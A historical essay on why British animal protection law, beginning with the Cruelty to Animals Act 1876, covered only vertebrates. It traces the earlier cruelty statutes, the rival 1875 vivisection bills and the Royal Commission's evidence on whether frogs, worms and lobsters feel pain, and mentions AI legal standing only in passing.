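# Why Animal Protection Law Stopped at Vertebrates: The 1876 Act, Its Successors and the First Legal Lines for AI

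## Which animals British law protected before 1875

The Cruelty to Animals Act 1876 regulated experiments on live animals in Britain and Ireland. Susan Hamilton (2013), in *On the Cruelty to Animals Act, 15 August 1876*, calls it the first legislation of its kind in the world. Scientists needed a licence from the Home Secretary, the minister in charge of policing and criminal law, to perform any experiment "calculated to give pain", meaning likely to give pain. As a rule, they also had to keep the animal under anaesthetic throughout. The Act stayed in force until the 1980s. Its last section reads in full: "This Act shall not apply to invertebrate animals" (Irish Statute Book, *Cruelty to Animals Act 1876*).

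Invertebrates are animals without a backbone, such as jellyfish, worms, insects, crabs and octopuses. They make up well over 90% of described animal species. After 1876, a physiologist needed a licence for a painful experiment on a frog but not for the same experiment on a lobster. Later British and European laws kept this boundary with small changes. Legislators now writing the first rules on whether an AI system can have legal standing must also draw a boundary.

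None of Parliament's earlier cruelty laws contained the words "vertebrate" or "invertebrate". Whether they protected an animal depended on what people used it for and whether it lived among them.

### Livestock and domestic animals, 1822 to 1854

Parliament passed its first general statute against cruelty to animals in July 1822. People called it Martin's Act, after Richard Martin, the MP for Galway who had promoted it. *An Act to Prevent the Cruel and Improper Treatment of Cattle* made it an offence to "wantonly and cruelly" beat or otherwise mistreat horses, mules, asses, oxen, cows, sheep "or other Cattle". The fine was between ten shillings and five pounds, and offenders who did not pay could go to prison for up to three months. According to BRANCH, an online collection of essays on nineteenth-century Britain, the first man prosecuted was Bill Burns, for beating his donkey, which Martin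 brought into court.

Dogs, cats and pigs were not on the list. Nor, the courts held, did "other Cattle" include bulls.

In 1835 Parliament replaced Martin's Act with the wider *Cruelty to Animals Act*, which added the bull, calf, lamb and dog by name and ended its list with "any other Cattle or domestic Animal". Its preamble cites the sufferings of "dumb Animals", but also the "Demoralization of the People" and the danger to life and property from badly driven cattle. The Act covered wild animals mainly through a ban on keeping any place for fighting or baiting a "Bull, Bear, Badger, Dog, or other Animal", wild or domestic. Someone who tortured a badger in private, with no dogs and no pit, committed no offence. The clause's wording suggests that Parliament extended the law to wild animals here because it considered such places "great Nuisances and Annoyances to the Neighbourhood" and bad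 for the morals of those who went to them.

In 1849 Parliament passed a new *Cruelty to Animals Act*. Section 2 set a fine of up to five pounds for anyone who should "cruelly beat, ill-treat, over-drive, abuse, or torture" any animal, and dropped the old word "wantonly". Section 29 limited "animal" to the animals on the 1835 list, together with the hog, pig, sow, goat and cat, "or any other domestic animal". The Act did not extend to Scotland, for which Parliament passed a separate law in 1850, *Cruelty to Animals Scotland*, on "Horses, Cattle, and other domestic Animals".

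A lawyer could argue that a hen was not a domestic animal in this sense, because the list named only four-legged animals. Parliament removed the doubt in 1854 with *An Act to amend an Act of the Twelfth and Thirteenth Years* of Queen Victoria's reign, which defined "animal" as a domestic animal of any "Kind or Species whatever, and whether a Quadruped or not".

So for the two decades before the vivisection controversy, English cruelty law protected only domesticated animals, but they could be of any species. Read literally, it might have covered a hive of honeybees, though there is no sign that Parliament was thinking of bees. Most of the 1854 Act is about dogs that pulled carts and who should pay to feed impounded livestock.

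Parliament had named dogs and cats, but not frogs, the staple of the physiology laboratory. The Royal Commission that the government appointed in 1875 to look into animal experiments noted that the 1849 Act left "frogs, rabbits, guinea-pigs and other animals, entirely unprotected", and it doubted whether the Act applied to experiments even on domestic animals.

### What the Lords meant by "animal"

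On 2 July 1874 the Earl of Harrowby asked the House of Lords to extend the 1849 Act to wild animals, with exemptions for fishing, hunting, shooting and the destruction of vermin. As reported in Hansard, the record of parliamentary proceedings, the debate was short and rather confused.

Viscount Portman, who moved to reject the bill, mocked its drafting. Harrowby wanted to apply the whole of section 29 to wild as well as domestic animals, but the section also defined "justice" and "constable", so Portman asked whether there was now to be a "wild justice of the peace". His serious point rested on *ejusdem generis*, the rule that courts read general words in a statute as covering only things of the same kind as the particular ones beside them. On that reading the bill would add only the wild counterparts of the listed beasts, and Portman could think of few in England: possibly some wild cats,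 and the wild cattle in Chillingham Park.

Harrowby "was understood to say" that fish were "undoubtedly" animals. The Bishop of Gloucester and Bristol, borrowing the language of Genesis, said the word covered every living creature. He also told the House about a man who had trapped some rats, kept them for a while, and then hung them alive before a fire to roast. The magistrate had to let him go because the rats were not domestic animals. Lord Denman thought a court could have convicted without hesitation, because a once-wild animal that was completely in someone's power was no longer wild. A frog in a laboratory tank might have had some protection on Denman's reading, but it had none on the magistrate's.

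The Lord Chancellor objected on practical grounds that much of the 1849 Act concerned the conveyance of animals, slaughterhouse records and the feeding of impounded beasts, and hardly any of that made sense for wild animals. He advised a separate bill simply against torturing them, and Harrowby withdrew his own bill. Nobody in the debate mentioned backbones, insects or shellfish. Speakers named no animals beyond fish, though the bishop also used sweeping phrases. The Lords had not settled whether the law covered a rat in a trap.

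### Where the backbone came in

The division between vertebrates and invertebrates that Parliament adopted in 1876 came from French zoology. In the eighteenth century the Swedish naturalist Linnaeus had sorted animals into six classes: mammals, birds, amphibians (including reptiles), fishes, insects, and "worms", his class for nearly everything else. When the natural history museum in Paris reorganised in 1793, Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, until then a botanist, became professor of insects and worms. Only the other four classes had vertebrae, and in 1801 he published *Système des animaux sans vertèbres* ("System of Animals Without Vertebrae").

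His colleague Georges Cuvier argued that invertebrates did not form one group. In 1812 he divided the animal kingdom into four branches of equal rank, based on body plan and above all on the nervous system: vertebrates, molluscs, jointed animals such as insects and crabs, and radially built animals such as jellyfish and starfish. "Invertebrate" was then only a collective name for the last three branches, and an octopus, a mollusc, had no more in common with a jellyfish than with a trout.

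Cuvier and Lamarck were classifying bodies, and neither offered the backbone as a test of which animals feel pain, although Cuvier's use of the nervous system could easily give a later reader that impression. Lamarck, who had named the invertebrates, believed that many of them could feel. In 1815 he sorted animals into the apathetic, the sensitive and the intelligent, and he placed insects, crustaceans and molluscs among the sensitive.

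The division between vertebrates and invertebrates was convenient for legislators. By the 1870s it was ordinary textbook knowledge, and for practical purposes an animal either has a backbone or lacks one. The category of domestic animals was harder to apply, because whether a rat was domestic depended on its history and on the magistrate's judgment.

### Experiments become a public matter

Britain came late to experimental physiology, the study of how living bodies work by intervening in them. *Animal Experiments in Biomedical Research* describes Britain as losing ground to Germany and France, while influential opponents of vivisection, including Queen Victoria, made the climate unfriendly to such work. Vivisection was the usual word for experiments on living animals, especially those that involved cutting. Hamilton reports that John Burdon Sanderson, a leading physiologist, put the number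 of experimental physiologists in the country at about fifteen.

British protest at first looked abroad. In 1863 campaigners exposed the veterinary college at Alfort, near Paris, where students practised operations on live horses to train their hands. The reformer Frances Power Cobbe published an essay on the claims of animals in response and, according to *An Anglocentric History of Anaesthetics and Analgesics*, petitioned the physiologist Moritz Schiff in the same year to spare his animals as much pain as he could. British scientists knew of the feeling and to some extent shared it. In 1871 the British Association for the Advancement of Science published a code of four rules:

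- to use an anaesthetic in every experiment that allowed it;
- to inflict no pain merely to demonstrate a fact already known;
- to leave painful research to skilled people with proper instruments and laboratories;
- to perform no operations on live animals just to give veterinary students practice.

The code had no legal force.

The *Handbook for the Physiological Laboratory*, which Burdon Sanderson edited and wrote with three colleagues, appeared in 1873. It was a practical manual "intended for beginners in physiological work", according to its introduction. Hamilton notes that the *Handbook* nowhere told those beginners when or how to use anaesthetics, and did not refer to the code of 1871. Its index did list curare, a poison that paralyses an animal without dulling sensation. Burdon Sanderson later explained that anaesthesia was "a thing taken for granted" and that he had not been writing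 for people outside his craft. That is believable of the fifteen physiologists, but it is a weaker defence of a book for beginners, who had yet to learn what the craft took for granted. Cobbe read the book as proof that the practices she had opposed on the Continent had arrived in England.

Critics gained a more concrete case in August 1874, when the French physiologist Eugene Magnan demonstrated the effects of alcohol and absinthe on two dogs at the British Medical Association's meeting in Norwich. The Spectator of 29 August reprinted an account. Assistants strapped the dogs down with their muzzles bound, and Magnan opened a vein in the thigh of each. The dog that received alcohol soon lost consciousness and died. The one that received absinthe had an epileptic fit that lasted about an hour and then recovered. Two doctors who objected were threatened with ejection, and the meeting voted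 to let Magnan continue. Hamilton adds that the president of the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland cut one of the dogs loose and called the magistrates.

John Colam, secretary of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA), brought a prosecution. Magnan did not answer the summons, so in December the Norwich magistrates heard the case against the local doctors who had arranged the demonstration. Hamilton counts three of them; *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object*, an article on the Royal Commission, counts four. Medical witnesses, including the surgeon Sir William Fergusson, testified that the experiment was cruel and could teach nobody anything new. The magistrates dismissed the summons because there was no proof that the Norwich doctors had taken part, but refused to award them costs. The Spectator of 12 December thought that Magnan would have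 been punished had he appeared, and *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object* takes the refusal of costs as a sign that the magistrates thought the case worth bringing.

Hamilton writes that the charge was cruelty under Martin's Act of 1822, but Parliament had repealed that Act in 1835, and the law in force was the 1849 Act, as amended. The mistake is an old one, because people kept using the old name after the repeal. As late as 1877, in Hansard's *Bill 7 Second Reading*, an MP told the Commons that "Martin's Act is the Act under which prosecutions for cruelty are conducted" and complained that it covered only domestic animals.

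### General cruelty law and research law

The prosecutors at Norwich had about as strong a case as existing law allowed. Magnan had experimented on dogs, which Parliament had protected by name for almost forty years. They could not have prosecuted him for using frogs. He had also performed the experiment in front of a roomful of doctors, some of whom opposed it.

The 1849 Act was a general cruelty law, which prohibited ill-treating animals in ordinary life and was enforced only after the event. If somebody saw a carter flog a horse, they could complain to a justice of the peace, who heard witnesses and decided whether the flogging was cruel. Anybody could complain, and the complainant received half of the fine. The Act did not regulate who could keep a horse or what the carter had to do beforehand, and it could be applied to events in a private laboratory only if a witness came forward.

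Research law, which licenses and restricts experiments on live animals, mostly sets conditions before an experiment takes place. The 1876 Act specified the permitted purposes of experiments, required experimenters to hold a licence, and provided for inspectors to visit registered laboratories. It also gave scientists a protection that carters never had, since nobody could prosecute a licensed person without the Home Secretary's written assent.

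The two kinds of law need different definitions of "animal". A general cruelty law can use a vague word like "domestic", because a magistrate will settle doubtful cases as they arise. Under a licensing law, a scientist has to know before starting an experiment whether the animal requires a licence. A list of farm animals was useless for this, since it left out the frogs and guinea pigs on which much of the work was done. The bishop's "every living creature" would have required a licence for a painful experiment on a snail.

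## The two vivisection bills of 1875

In May 1875 Parliament received two rival bills on animal experiments. On 4 May, according to Hansard, Lord Henniker presented the House of Lords with a bill "for regulating the practice of Vivisection", which Frances Power Cobbe had initiated. On 12 May the chemist Lyon Playfair, MP for the universities of Edinburgh and St Andrews, introduced a bill in the Commons to prevent "abuse and cruelty in Experiments on Animals", as Hansard gives its title. Charles Darwin and a group of physiologists were behind Playfair's bill.

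The bill from Henniker, who also appears under his other title, Lord Hartismere, protected "any living vertebrate animal". The main clauses of Playfair's bill referred to "any live animal". On the face of it, the critics of vivisection limited their bill to vertebrates and the scientists did not.

### Cobbe's memorial

In December 1874, the month the Norwich case came to court, Cobbe began to circulate a memorial, or signed appeal, asking the RSPCA to put a bill restricting vivisection before Parliament. Seventy-eight medical men signed it, according to the editors' notes to *To T. H. Huxley 14 January 1875*, a letter in the online collection Epsilon. They included Sir William Fergusson, who had testified at Norwich. A deputation delivered the memorial on 25 January, but the RSPCA did not take it to Parliament.

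Cobbe found other allies. Frederick Elliot drafted a bill based on the memorial, with the support of Lord Coleridge, the lord chief justice, and William Hart Dyke, the Conservative whip in the Commons. Cobbe later led the movement to abolish vivisection, but this bill would have allowed it under licence and inspection.

Darwin had refused to sign the memorial. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Darwin and vivisection*, he sympathised with its aim but objected to what he called a "monstrous" attack on the German scientist Rudolf Virchow, who had experimented with parasitic *Trichinae* worms. His wife Emma wrote privately to Cobbe to wish her well.

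### The scientists' draft

Darwin thought a Parliament ignorant of science might pass a law that crippled physiology. In January he urged the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley to organise a counter-petition asking for "reasonable legislation". Huxley agreed that this was right in itself and also "the best method of taking the wind out of the enemy's sails" (quoted in Rob Boddice's *Darwin's Compromise*).

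They were still working on a petition when the solicitor William Shaen visited Darwin on 11 April with news of Elliot's bill. Darwin wrote to Burdon Sanderson that afternoon that "We have not a day to lose", and called the physiologists and naturalists who thought it would blow over "mad".

Richard Buckley Litchfield, Darwin's son-in-law, drew up the bill. His first sketch, which the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Vivisection* prints in full, has thirteen sections and a schedule of forms. It refers throughout to "living animals" or "any animal" and defines neither. Under section 9, anyone without a licence who caused pain to any animal in an experiment would face the penalties of the 1849 Act, as though the animal were a domestic one. Read literally, this covered a snail if the court believed a snail could feel pain.

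Darwin showed the draft to Sir John Lubbock, the naturalist and MP, who thought it "very important for physiology" that the bill should first strike people as humane. Darwin passed this advice to Litchfield in a letter of 24 April. The draft had opened with a statement that the public benefited when scientists pursued medicine and physiology "in the most effectual manner", but the bill Playfair introduced opened with the need "to prevent cruelty and abuse".

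The humane language may have been more than a tactic. The historian Richard French portrayed Darwin as a soldier in Huxley's campaign to keep experiments free of government regulation, but David Feller's *Dog fight* (2009) argues that this picture relies too much on Huxley's own account. Feller holds that Darwin and Cobbe agreed on humane treatment and on the need to ban some kinds of experiment. The sketch gives Feller some support, since it required experimenters to kill a seriously injured animal as soon as the experiment ended. Henniker's bill had no such requirement.

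Darwin's papers also contain an undated draft by an unnamed author, which Darwin Online's *An Act for restricting the vivisection of dumb animals* (2025) transcribes. The draft would have banned all experiments by dissection on live animals that were not insensible, with no exception for research. It refers to "dumb animals", again without defining the term.

### What each bill would have allowed

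| | Henniker's bill | Playfair's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | "any living vertebrate animal" | "any live animal" in the main clauses |
| Acts covered | Cutting, wounding, electric current or "other appliances", and inducing painful disease, for physiological research or demonstration | Any experiment "causing pain, or of a nature to cause pain" |
| Place | Registered premises only | Anywhere |
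| Inspection | By inspectors of anatomy, at any time | None |
| With anaesthetic | No personal licence needed | No licence needed, but only for new discovery |
| Without anaesthetic | Six-month licence, costing up to £10 | Five-year licence, or for as long as a professor held the post |
| Teaching demonstrations | Allowed on the same terms as research | Banned |
| Records | None required | Register of experiments without anaesthetic |
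| Maximum penalty | £20 | £50 or three months in prison |

Henniker's bill mainly regulated the places used for vivisection. A member of a college of physicians or surgeons had to sign the notice that put a laboratory on the register, and the entry lapsed after a year unless someone renewed it. The inspectors of anatomy, who already supervised the schools that dissected human bodies, could visit at any time. A magistrate could send the police to search an unregistered place. The bill's clause on anaesthetics expressly excluded curare, a paralysing poison.

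Playfair's bill mainly regulated individual experimenters, and only those who wanted to work without anaesthetic. They had to show that they were seeking a new discovery and that making the animal insensible would defeat the experiment. Most applicants needed a certificate from both the head of a leading scientific or medical body and a professor, but applicants who were professors needed only the signature of a university or college officer. Unlike Henniker's bill, Playfair's also protected experimenters who kept to its conditions from prosecution under the 1849 Act.

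The two bills would have treated some experiments in opposite ways. Henniker's would have allowed a lecturer to open the chest of an anaesthetised frog and show students its beating heart, provided the room was registered, while Playfair's would have made this an offence. An amateur who experimented on an anaesthetised guinea pig in his unregistered lodgings to discover new facts would have broken Henniker's law but not Playfair's. Henniker's bill would not have applied to either experiment if the animal had been a live lobster.

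The Spectator's *The Vivisection-Restriction Bills*, published on 15 May, welcomed both bills and found only one important difference of principle between them. Playfair's bill placed no check on experiments under anaesthetic, or on those that "only profess to be so conducted". A man might use up a "hecatomb of guinea-pigs" in his own house, and nobody would have the power to test his claim that they had felt nothing, nor would any scientist inform on a colleague. This criticism was fair, but the magazine was too generous to Henniker when it described all experiments under his bill as the responsibility of "some scientific man". A college member had to sign the notice for the premises, but no clause restricted who could experiment there on anaesthetised animals.

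The Spectator also defended both bills against humanitarians who thought that licensing cruelty meant approving of it. It did not mention that one bill covered only vertebrates.

French, quoted by Hamilton, attributes the differences between the bills to "two independent attacks on the same complex question" more than to irreconcilable views. He is right about the contents, since both bills accepted painful experiments under some conditions. But the bills were not entirely independent, because the scientists hurried their draft into a bill to stop the other one. Burdon Sanderson hoped that even if Playfair's bill failed, it would "effectually bar out the other, most objectionable measure".

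### Who first wrote "vertebrate"

That hope comes from Burdon Sanderson's letter to Darwin of 8 May 1875, which also complicates the contrast between the bills. He wrote that Playfair had shown him the bill that morning, with procedure clauses added "and the Definition clauses relating to the words 'Animal' & 'Experiment'". He did not quote the definitions. The bill's chief provisions, from the general ban in section 1 to the right of appeal in section 10, do not include one, and the wording has not been established. The obvious place to look for it is Appendix III of the Royal Commission's report, which prints both bills at pages 337 and 338.

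Playfair's account is hard to reconcile with Burdon Sanderson's. In his letter to Darwin of 27 May, he insisted that he had corrected only errors of parliamentary form, "beyond adding two clauses", one on summary jurisdiction (trial by magistrates) and one on appeal. These match sections 9 and 10. Perhaps he regarded definitions as a matter of form, or perhaps the scientists had already put them into their revised draft. The definitions may also have been dropped in the four days before he introduced the bill.

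There are two clues to what the definition said, if it survived. A summary in the edition of Darwin's correspondence, citing the Commission's printing, contrasts Henniker's bill with Playfair's and says that Henniker's defined vivisection as experimentation on a living vertebrate. This suggests that Playfair's had no such limit, though the remark is made in passing. Huxley also complained, after seeing Playfair's bill, that he could no longer use frogs to demonstrate basic physiology. "Animal" must therefore have included at least some cold-blooded animals. Frogs are vertebrates, so his complaint doesn't show whether the word also covered invertebrates such as snails or lobsters.

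Even without the missing text, the word "vertebrate" probably came first from the critics' side. Henniker's bill was before the Lords four days before Burdon Sanderson reported the definition clauses, and by then Playfair had met Henniker to discuss the two measures. If Playfair did write "vertebrate" into his own bill, he could have taken it from Henniker's. The scientists could claim priority only if the word was already in their revised draft of 24 April, but the editors of Darwin's correspondence describe the main changes after the first sketch as changes in the order of the clauses.

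It is less certain that the scientists wanted a wider law. If Playfair's definition also stopped at vertebrates, the two sides agreed on the boundary before the Commission heard any witnesses. Otherwise, the physiologists' bill covered some invertebrates, which the bill Cobbe had asked for did not.

Neither Darwin's letters of that spring nor his editors' account of the drafting records why Henniker's side chose the word. Cobbe's autobiography reprints the principal paragraphs of her memorial, and a volume of replies to her appeals survives at Hull University Archives, catalogued as *Beginning the movement against vivisection*. A reason may turn up in either, or in Elliot's papers. Until then, we can only guess whether the drafters thought invertebrates felt no pain or were making a concession to the physiologists.

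Henniker's definition of vivisection did not depend on pain, except where it dealt with disease. Without the word "vertebrate", it would have included cutting a live earthworm in a physiology class, whether or not anyone thought earthworms felt pain. Litchfield's sketch required deciding whether each kind of animal could feel pain, but under Henniker's clause nobody had to decide this for an octopus, because an experiment on an octopus did not count as vivisection.

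### Why both bills gave way

The scientists' alliance broke up within a fortnight of the bill's introduction. Litchfield's sketch had allowed teachers to demonstrate on animals under anaesthetic. The bill as introduced permitted experiments "for the purpose of new scientific discovery, but for no other purpose". This outlawed the demonstrations that the new physiology courses depended on, even under anaesthetic.

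Huxley, who was teaching a class of more than 340 in Edinburgh, told Darwin on 19 May that the professors there were "up in arms" and that he might have to repudiate the bill publicly because the newspapers had linked his name to it. He could not believe that Burdon Sanderson had seen the text. Darwin passed on the complaint in a letter to Playfair on 26 May, calling the supposed ban on demonstrations "monstrous". Playfair replied that he had pointed out the bill's effect on demonstrations to Burdon Sanderson, who had told him that physiologists felt they must give them up given the state of public feeling.

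Burdon Sanderson was by then as dismayed as Huxley, and blamed the change on "men whose avowed object is the suppression of science". But his letter of 8 May shows that he had seen a version of the bill before Playfair introduced it, and had not told Darwin of any objection. Playfair's account is therefore at least plausible. Darwin preferred to think the change was an accident. In November he sent the Royal Commission his group's draft with the differences marked, and in his covering letter he called the ban on demonstrations with insensible animals the important one.

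By the time Darwin complained to Playfair, neither bill had a chance of passing. Private members had introduced both late in the session, without government backing. Darwin had heard in April, secondhand from a Treasury minister, that there could be no action that year. On 24 May the Home Secretary, Richard Cross, announced that a Royal Commission would investigate first, a standard way to collect evidence on a difficult subject before legislating.

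Cross explained the decision to the Commons the following year, as recorded in Hansard's *Bill 250 second reading*. He said that many people "of the very highest character" wanted to stop experiments altogether, and that many scientists thought any control would do harm. Parliament did not know how many experiments took place or of what kind, and the government did not think it could legislate until it knew. These views describe the people who would have fought over the two bills better than they describe the two bills, both of which would have controlled experiments without stopping them.

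Playfair told Darwin that he had never much liked the bill and that there was "no need mourning over a dead lion". He tried to make sure that physiologists would be represented on the Commission. Huxley had vowed never to sit on another commission if he could help it, but he supposed that he would have to serve on this one.

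## What the Royal Commission heard about animals and pain

The government appointed the Royal Commission on 22 June 1875. Viscount Cardwell, a former Secretary of State for War, chaired it. The other members included three more politicians, Lord Winmarleigh, W. E. Forster and Sir John Karslake, and the surgeon John Eric Erichsen, who had experimented on dogs in the 1840s. Huxley was there to defend physiology, and the magazine editor Richard Holt Hutton to argue against it. By December they had asked their witnesses, most of whom were doctors and physiologists, more than 6,000 questions. They dated their report 8 January 1876.

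Much of the questioning was about whether experimenters were cruel and how a law might restrain them. The question of which animals could suffer came up mainly because experts had disagreed for more than twenty years about whether a frog without a brain could feel.

### Frogs without brains

When someone touches a hot stove, the arm jerks back before the person feels pain. Physiologists call this reflex action. A signal travels along a sensory nerve to the spinal cord and back along a motor nerve to the muscles, so the movement does not need the brain. The English doctor Marshall Hall had worked this out in the 1830s, partly by watching what animals could still do after he cut off their heads.

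Frogs suited this research because a frog's body stays alive for hours after an experimenter destroys its brain, an operation called pithing. A pithed frog sits where somebody puts it and draws up its leg if somebody pinches its toe. These responses are easy to explain as reflexes, but some of the frog's other behavior is harder to explain.

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published a book on the sensory functions of the spinal cord in vertebrates. He put acid on a beheaded frog's thigh, and the frog wiped it off with the foot on the same side. He then cut off that foot and applied the acid again. The frog moved the stump but couldn't reach the spot, and after some restless movements it used its other foot instead. Pflüger did not believe a mere mechanism would change its method when the first one failed, so he concluded that the spinal cord had a consciousness of its own.

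Friedrich Goltz answered him in 1869. He slowly heated an intact frog and a brainless one in water. The intact frog grew restless at about 25°C and tried to escape, while the brainless one sat still until the heat killed it. Goltz reasoned that the spinal cord would have felt the heat if it could feel anything, so the wiping movements had to be the work of a very elaborate machine. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the water also heated the frog's insides. Michael Foster, who taught physiology at Cambridge, argued in 1873 that the warmth was dulling the spinal cord itself.

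Huxley agreed with Goltz, but his best evidence came from people. He had asked in an 1870 paper whether a frog has a soul, and he returned to the subject in an 1874 address to the British Association in Belfast. A man with a severed spinal cord will pull his leg away if someone tickles the sole of his foot, and will say that he felt nothing. So a movement can look purposeful and involve no feeling, and Huxley thought it reasonable to conclude that the brainless frog felt nothing either. He also suggested that even in an intact animal, feeling has no effect on the body's movements and accompanies them much as the whistle accompanies a steam engine. But he thought animals probably did feel, and since a mistake would have terrible consequences for domestic animals, he preferred to err on the safe side and treat them as "weaker brethren".

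George Henry Lewes, a critic and self-taught physiologist, drew the opposite conclusion from the same frogs. He held that because the spinal cord and the brain consist of the same sort of nervous tissue, they must have the same basic property, so if the brain could feel, the spinal cord could too. He also pointed out that behaviour is our only evidence of feeling in any creature but ourselves. Someone who believes an intact frog feels because it wipes off acid needs a good reason to deny feeling to a headless frog that does the same.

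Huxley's patient seems to be a good reason to doubt Lewes's view, but he does not quite settle the matter. He speaks with his brain, which his injury has cut off from the lower part of the cord, so if anything below the injury did feel the tickling, he would not know. But this defence makes Lewes's view very hard to test, since no observation of a patient could then count against it.

The dispute had a practical side, because pithing was an alternative to chloroform. On Huxley's view a pithed frog could not suffer, and an experimenter who took a moment to destroy the brain had done all that humanity required. On Lewes's view the experimenter could not be sure. (Even Lewes was talking about sensation, and a spinal cord might have some sort of sensation without anything as bad as pain.)

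Neither argument gave the backbone any special importance. Huxley's depended on the brain and left open how much of a brain an animal needed. Lewes's principle about nervous tissue, if sound, applied to any animal with nerve centres, including snails and lobsters.

### What the witnesses said about frogs

The witnesses disagreed about frogs at least as much as the theorists did.

| Witness | Evidence | Question |
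|---|---|---|
| Alfred Swayne Taylor, toxicologist, Guy's Hospital | Putting a frog in water at 40°C was as cruel as putting a warm-blooded animal in boiling water | 1258–1259 |
| John Simon, medical officer of the Privy Council | Had no doubt that frogs were fully sensible to pain | 1499 |
| F. W. Pavy, physiologist, Guy's Hospital | A healthy frog would not suffer very much from being put into boiling water | 2159 |
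| Emanuel Klein, Brown Institution, London | Did not rate the frog's sensibility very high, and never gave frogs anaesthetics | 3538, 3562 |
| Edward Schäfer, University College London | Never gave frogs anaesthetics; nobody knew which one to use, or whether it would hurt as much as the operation | 3797 |
| Joseph Lister, surgeon, Edinburgh | Did not think the frog's sufferings worth serious consideration | 4420 |
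| John Cleland, anatomist, Galway | Had tried to decide how far frogs feel and had reached no conclusion; it had never occurred to him to anaesthetise one | 4614–4615 |
| Francis Sibson, physician, London | Heating an animal to death caused no great suffering, though Goltz's boiling of a frog was "a horrible idea" | 4745, 4750 |
| Arthur Gamgee, physiologist, Manchester | After cutting off a frog's head he crushed it at once, in case it could still feel | 5414 |

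Robert McDonnell, a Dublin surgeon, always gave his frogs an anaesthetic.

These answers concern different things. Lister was saying how much a frog's pain mattered, and Cleland was unsure whether frogs felt any. Schäfer's difficulty was with the drugs, and he could have had it while believing that frogs feel a great deal. His defence has some force, since in 1875 doctors could not reliably anaesthetise a horse or a dog either. The veterinary surgeon Pritchard said at question 798 that he would never think of giving chloroform to a dog, because dogs seemed to resist it for a time and then suddenly went under and could not be brought round. But McDonnell evidently had a method for frogs that satisfied him, and Schäfer did not say that he had looked for one.

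Gamgee was almost certain that a severed human head feels nothing. But he thought a severed frog's head might go on feeling for a while, because the tissues of a cold-blooded animal survive longer without blood. He took this as a reason for extra care with frogs, though others used the same fact to dismiss concern for them.

Sibson's evidence on frogs deserves less weight because he also underestimated human suffering. He told the Commissioners that the early stages of starvation involved only "a very slight discomfort" (question 4787), and he agreed that this held for shipwrecked sailors (question 4789).

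Witnesses' beliefs about whether frogs felt pain did not predict whether they supported a law. Simon was certain that frogs felt pain, but he opposed licensing, which he said would treat physiologists like "publicans and prostitutes". Lewes, who thought even a headless frog had sensation, told the Commissioners at question 6343 that he would look with great suspicion on any definite restriction. Lister treated the frog's pain as a minor matter and also opposed a law. All three may have objected mainly to outsiders supervising educated men, in which case better evidence about frogs would not have changed their minds.

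Passing remarks suggested that some witnesses thought frogs mattered less than other animals. Schäfer guessed that Carl Ludwig's laboratory in Leipzig used hundreds of animals a year, over a hundred of them rabbits and dogs, "without counting the frog". The principal of Edinburgh's veterinary college, a Professor Williams, had certified in writing that his college experimented on "only frogs", evidently expecting this to reassure people. After other evidence showed that he and his students had operated on conscious horses, he said that the horse had escaped his memory.

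Klein's evidence did the physiologists the most harm. He had come from Vienna four and a half years earlier and had written the first part of the *Handbook for the Physiological Laboratory*. Asked whether he had any regard for the sufferings of animals in his research, he replied "No regard at all" (question 3539). He chloroformed cats because they scratched and dogs because they howled. He agreed that the same motive would not apply to rabbits, which did not howl (question 3604), although he did give them a different drug, chloral hydrate. He also agreed that pithing a frog, which meant taking out part of its brain, was a short process, and that he did not bother with it because a physiologist "has a right to do as he likes with the animal".

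When the Commissioners sent Klein a proof to correct, he rewrote his answers so thoroughly that they refused to accept the new version. They printed the original in the minutes and the revision in an appendix. In the original, he said he never used anaesthetics on "frogs and the lower animals". In the revision, this became "frogs and like animals". He may only have been improving his English, but the change largely excluded animals ranked below frogs, which the original wording had covered.

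### Worms, lobsters and snails

Invertebrates appear in the evidence at least twice, both times as comparisons from outside the laboratory. George Humphry, professor of anatomy at Cambridge, brought up a worm on a fish-hook. Boddice, in *Species of Compassion*, quotes him as saying that its "violent contortions" did not necessarily indicate suffering. Humphry reasoned that men under chloroform struggle and epileptics convulse without feeling pain. He also thought that animals could not suffer as acutely as people because their nervous systems were comparatively small.

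This is the same kind of argument as Huxley's. People can tell us that their bodies sometimes move without feeling, so we should not read feeling into an animal's movements. It shows that the worm may be in no pain, but gives us no reason to think that it is in none, because the worm has had no chloroform and, as far as anyone knows, is not having a fit. Boddice found that physiologists commonly distrusted outward signs of pain, and he quotes James Crichton-Browne, head of the Wakefield asylum where David Ferrier did his early brain experiments, to similar effect. Stimulating the motor centres of a deeply anaesthetised animal could produce what looked like agony, but Crichton-Browne said there was no more agony in it than in a piano when someone strikes the keys. This is a fair point about an animal under deep anaesthesia, but it is much less obvious that it applies to one that is awake.

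The other invertebrate is the lobster in Klein's testimony. Explaining at question 3562 why he had no time to think about the animal he was experimenting on, he said that a cook putting a lobster into boiling water does not stop to ask what it feels, and that nobody could expect more of a physiologist. He kept the comparison in his revised version. It would persuade only people who already saw nothing wrong with boiling a lobster alive, and Klein seems to have assumed that this was true of the seven Commissioners.

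British physiologists were by then experimenting on invertebrates. In 1875 Foster and his Cambridge colleague A. G. Dew-Smith published a study of how electric currents affect the hearts of molluscs such as the snail. They wanted to know whether a heartbeat begins in the nerves or in the muscle, and the snail's heart was useful because they could find no nerve cells in it. George Romanes, a young friend of Darwin's, was cutting up live jellyfish on the Scottish coast to learn whether they had nerves. When he removed the rim of the bell in some species, the bell immediately and permanently stopped swimming, while the severed rim kept pulsing. The Royal Society published his results in 1876.

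Foster also told the Commissioners (question 2348) that legislation was unnecessary in Britain, but that physiology might even gain from it. A law on frogs and dogs would have affected his teaching. Parliament's definition of "animal" would have determined whether it also affected his work on snails.

Some witnesses did touch on that definition. At question 3048, William Turner, professor of anatomy at Edinburgh, asked what a law would mean by "live animal". He was worried about the word "live" rather than "animal", and said that defining life had been a difficulty since Aristotle. He then complained that men of science were not the only people who cut live animals, since farmers docked lambs' tails.

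Taylor came closer. He thought at question 1185 that an effective law should "in some way or other define the animals or class of animals" that it allowed people to use. Others proposed classes of their own:

- Lawson Cape, a retired London physician, would have forbidden vivisection of "highly organized" animals (question 1822).
- George Hoggan, a doctor who had worked in Claude Bernard's laboratory in Paris and came back a critic, wanted to confine experiments to less sensitive and less intelligent animals (question 3441).
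- Cleland, who had not known that the existing cruelty law covered only domestic animals, saw no objection to extending it to all mammals (question 4625).
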